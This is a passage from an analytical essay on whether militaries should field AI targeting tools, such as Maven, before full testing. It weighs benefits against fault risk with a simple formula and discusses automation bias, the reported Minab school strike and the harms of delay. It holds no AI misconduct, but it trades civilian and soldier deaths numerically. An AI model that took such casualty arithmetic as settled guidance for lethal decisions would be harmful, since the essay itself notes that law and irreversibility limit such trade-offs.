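A simple formula shows what these answers disagree about. Let b be the tool's benefit per day and t the number of days that fielding it before the test would save. Let q be the chance that the tool has a serious fault the test would have caught, and L the loss that the fault would cause in the meantime. Fielding first pays if

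bt > qL

Suppose the test takes 45 days, somewhat longer than the strike cell's 36-day plan. With b = 1, t = 45 and q = 5%, the left side is 45, so the break-even loss is 45 / 0.05 = 900. Early use is worthwhile unless the loss from the fault would exceed 900 days of the tool's benefit.

q isn't the tool's error rate. A tool that gets 2% of cases wrong in harmless ways may have no serious fault at all. The answer is sensitive to q, because the break-even loss is 4,500 if q is 1% and 225 if q is 20%. Nobody can know q with much confidence before the test, so a commander who fields first has to guess it.

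The examples below keep q at 5% and t at 45 days. All the other inputs are invented.

| Use | Benefit of early use (bt) | Loss if the fault exists (L) | Expected loss (qL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising maintenance reports | 450 staff hours saved | 450 staff hours | 22.5 staff hours | Field first |
| Ranking targets in a quiet period | 1 death prevented | 150 deaths | 7.5 deaths | Test first |
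| Ranking targets in heavy fighting | 45 deaths prevented | 150 deaths | 7.5 deaths | Field first |

At the depot, the tool saves ten staff hours a day. If it has a serious fault, staff would have to reread 45 days of reports, which would take 450 hours at 40 reports a day and 15 minutes each. This assumes that supervisors still open the full report whenever a defect could bring down an aircraft. If they stopped doing so, a fault in the tool could also lead to the death of a crew, and the decision to field it before a full check would no longer be easy.

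For the strike cell, the fault leads to one attack on a building with 150 civilians inside. Whether to wait depends on how many deaths faster targeting prevents. If it prevents one death a day, fielding first saves more lives than waiting unless q is above 30%. A q that high is plausible for a tool that officers put together in a day and nobody has tested on this mission.

The three answers differ in their inputs. Hegseth assumes a large b. Kane and Chaudhry expect b to stay small until operators trust the tool. Khlaaf and colleagues think that an enemy can deliberately raise q, and that L includes damage to the networks the model connects to. None of them estimates b, q or L for a particular mission. The Pentagon's published figures for generative AI are mostly about users and hours saved, so they don't help when the benefits and losses are measured in lives.

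Some testing is nearly always worth the wait. Suppose the strike cell's automated tests take one day and would catch half of all serious faults. If the tool passes, q falls from 5% to about 2.6%, while t falls from 45 days to 44. The break-even loss nearly doubles, from 900 to about 1,700, so even someone who shares Hegseth's priorities should want the quick tests first.

If a fault does steady damage of l per day, then L = lt, and the condition becomes b > ql. A shorter test reduces the benefit and the expected loss from fielding first in the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether fielding first is worthwhile.

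### What the formula leaves out

The benefit and the loss usually fall on different people. Faster targeting may protect the strike cell's own troops, while the people who live near the target bear most of the risk of a mistake. Subtracting the loss from the benefit assumes that a commander may trade one group's safety for the other's. The law also requires feasible precautions before each attack, however favourable the calculation looks.

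The formula also treats a 5% chance of 150 deaths as equal to 7.5 certain deaths. Many people would give the 5% chance more weight because it risks a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Starr's work separates the yearly risk to one person from the risk of a single event that kills many, and a society may set a stricter limit on the risk of such an event.

A mistaken strike could also widen a war. Khlaaf and colleagues cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often made choices that encouraged escalation, in hard-to-predict patterns. Those models are now old, and a ranking tool isn't used to decide whether to go to war. Still, even a small chance of a much larger conflict could outweigh everything else in L, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance.

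Rivals' responses could make early fielding more or less worthwhile. If an opponent fields a similar tool within weeks, most of the advantage disappears, and both sides are running models they haven't fully tested. But an early lead could also win a battle, or produce feedback that improves every later version. The benefit would then last well beyond the 45 days, and the formula would understate it. Hegseth's strategy relies on an early lead having this kind of lasting benefit.

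### Operators who stop checking

Several of the best-known failures involved automation bias. None of the three cases below was a failure of a general-purpose model.

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the batteries' automatic mode had conditioned their crews to trust its output unconditionally. More testing of the system alone might not have helped, because the Patriot had already undergone decades of testing. Testers would have had to examine the crew and the machine together, in conditions where the assumptions built into the machine were wrong.

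Maven averaged 60% accuracy in the 2024 comparison, still the latest public figure. Air Force Times reports that accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

A tool that is right 60% of the time can still help an analyst who is right 84% of the time. Suppose the analyst examines every image independently, the two make unrelated mistakes, and staff resolve every disagreement correctly. Both are then wrong on only 0.40 × 0.16 = 6.4% of images. But if the analyst accepts Maven's answer without looking in a share x of cases, the error rate is

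0.40x + 0.064(1 − x)

This exceeds the analyst's own 16% once x is above about 29%. Even under these generous assumptions, an analyst who accepts three answers in ten without checking them would do slightly worse with the tool than without it, and a test of the software alone could not show this.

Israel's Lavender system reportedly flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. At the reported 20 seconds per person, one reviewer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours. The Israeli military disputed this account when it appeared in 2024. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

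Officers reportedly put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, which would mean around 3,700 people wrongly flagged. If that is right, the users had this estimate and went ahead anyway. More evaluation would not have been enough without a limit on acceptable errors, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's demand for thresholds. Khlaaf and colleagues note that Lavender is not a foundation model, their term for a general-purpose model, but they treat it as a precedent for how armies might use one.

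### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026 is closer to the strike cell's situation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In interviews with the newspaper, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry blamed a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

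The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not linked to the targeting database.

The officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed CNN's account, in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify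 old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different software or different people.

Speed reduced the chances of catching the mistake. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven did much of that work in several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an optional vetting step that checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

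The evidence still doesn't point to a specific AI error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Claude was part of Maven at the time, but no public account shows that it processed the Minab record or recommended the site. However, over-reliance on AI now looks like a contributing cause, so "outdated intelligence" no longer seems to be the full explanation.

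An ordinary capability evaluation would probably have missed this problem, because Maven might have ranked the test cases well if their records were accurate. To expose it, testers would have had to plant out-of-date records and see whether crews checked them or assumed the software had. The strike cell's evaluation includes a test of this kind, using planted bad rankings.

These findings come from anonymous officials, and the full report may differ. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. United Nations investigators have already found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon declined to comment.

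### What waiting has cost

Evidence about the harm from delay is harder to find. A strike on a school leads to an investigation, but when soldiers die without a tool that is still being tested, investigators may never ask whether it would have saved them. The public record therefore probably understates that harm.

The most direct claim that delay causes harm comes from Bryon Kroger, who believes civilians died while software fixes waited for security approval, but this is one man's judgement. Militaries also make fatal mistakes without AI. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. If a well-tested tool could prevent some errors like that, each month without it risks more of them.

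The day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. A wounded officer alleged in a complaint to Congress that the post had "no dedicated protection" against such drones, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The unit had asked for more protection the week before but never received it, according to a Stars and Stripes report cited in International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. The Army's investigators concluded that everyone had made every effort to prevent loss of life.

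This case did not involve AI, and there is no evidence that testing caused the gap. In *우린 무방비였다”… AP가 입수한 ‘미군 6명 사망’ 육군 보고서*, the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's summary of Associated Press reporting, soldiers testify that they were told the equipment was not a priority. But the case does show that going without a defence can be just as deadly and irreversible as using a faulty one. Patriot crews face a similar dilemma, since a battery that waits too long may let a missile through.

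Ukraine is the usual example of what speed can achieve. Ukrainian drone makers and Russian jamming units keep changing their equipment in response to each other, so an update that spends 45 days in testing may arrive after the problem has changed. A bad update often loses only a cheap drone, and the crew sees the result at once. In the formula, b is high and L is low, which favours fielding first. Much of this work uses purpose-built software for navigation and image recognition, so it is weaker evidence about language models that rank targets.

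Fast fielding hasn't made automatic targeting reliable in Ukraine either. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In the Air Force Times copy of the article, a Ukrainian named Matviyuk says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

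Minab may offer the best argument for speed in targeting. After the strike, Palantir added software to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the software has already caught some anomalies. The Decoder describes a similar idea, in which software would compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. If such a check had been running in February, it might have flagged the school.

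A tool that can only raise doubts about a target is much safer to field early than one that proposes targets. If it raises a false alarm, officers lose time or miss a legitimate target. It is more serious if the tool fails to flag a school, and the harm is greatest if officers have stopped checking for themselves because they expect a warning. The strike cell could start using the tool after a day of automated tests, provided that officers kept doing all their existing checks.
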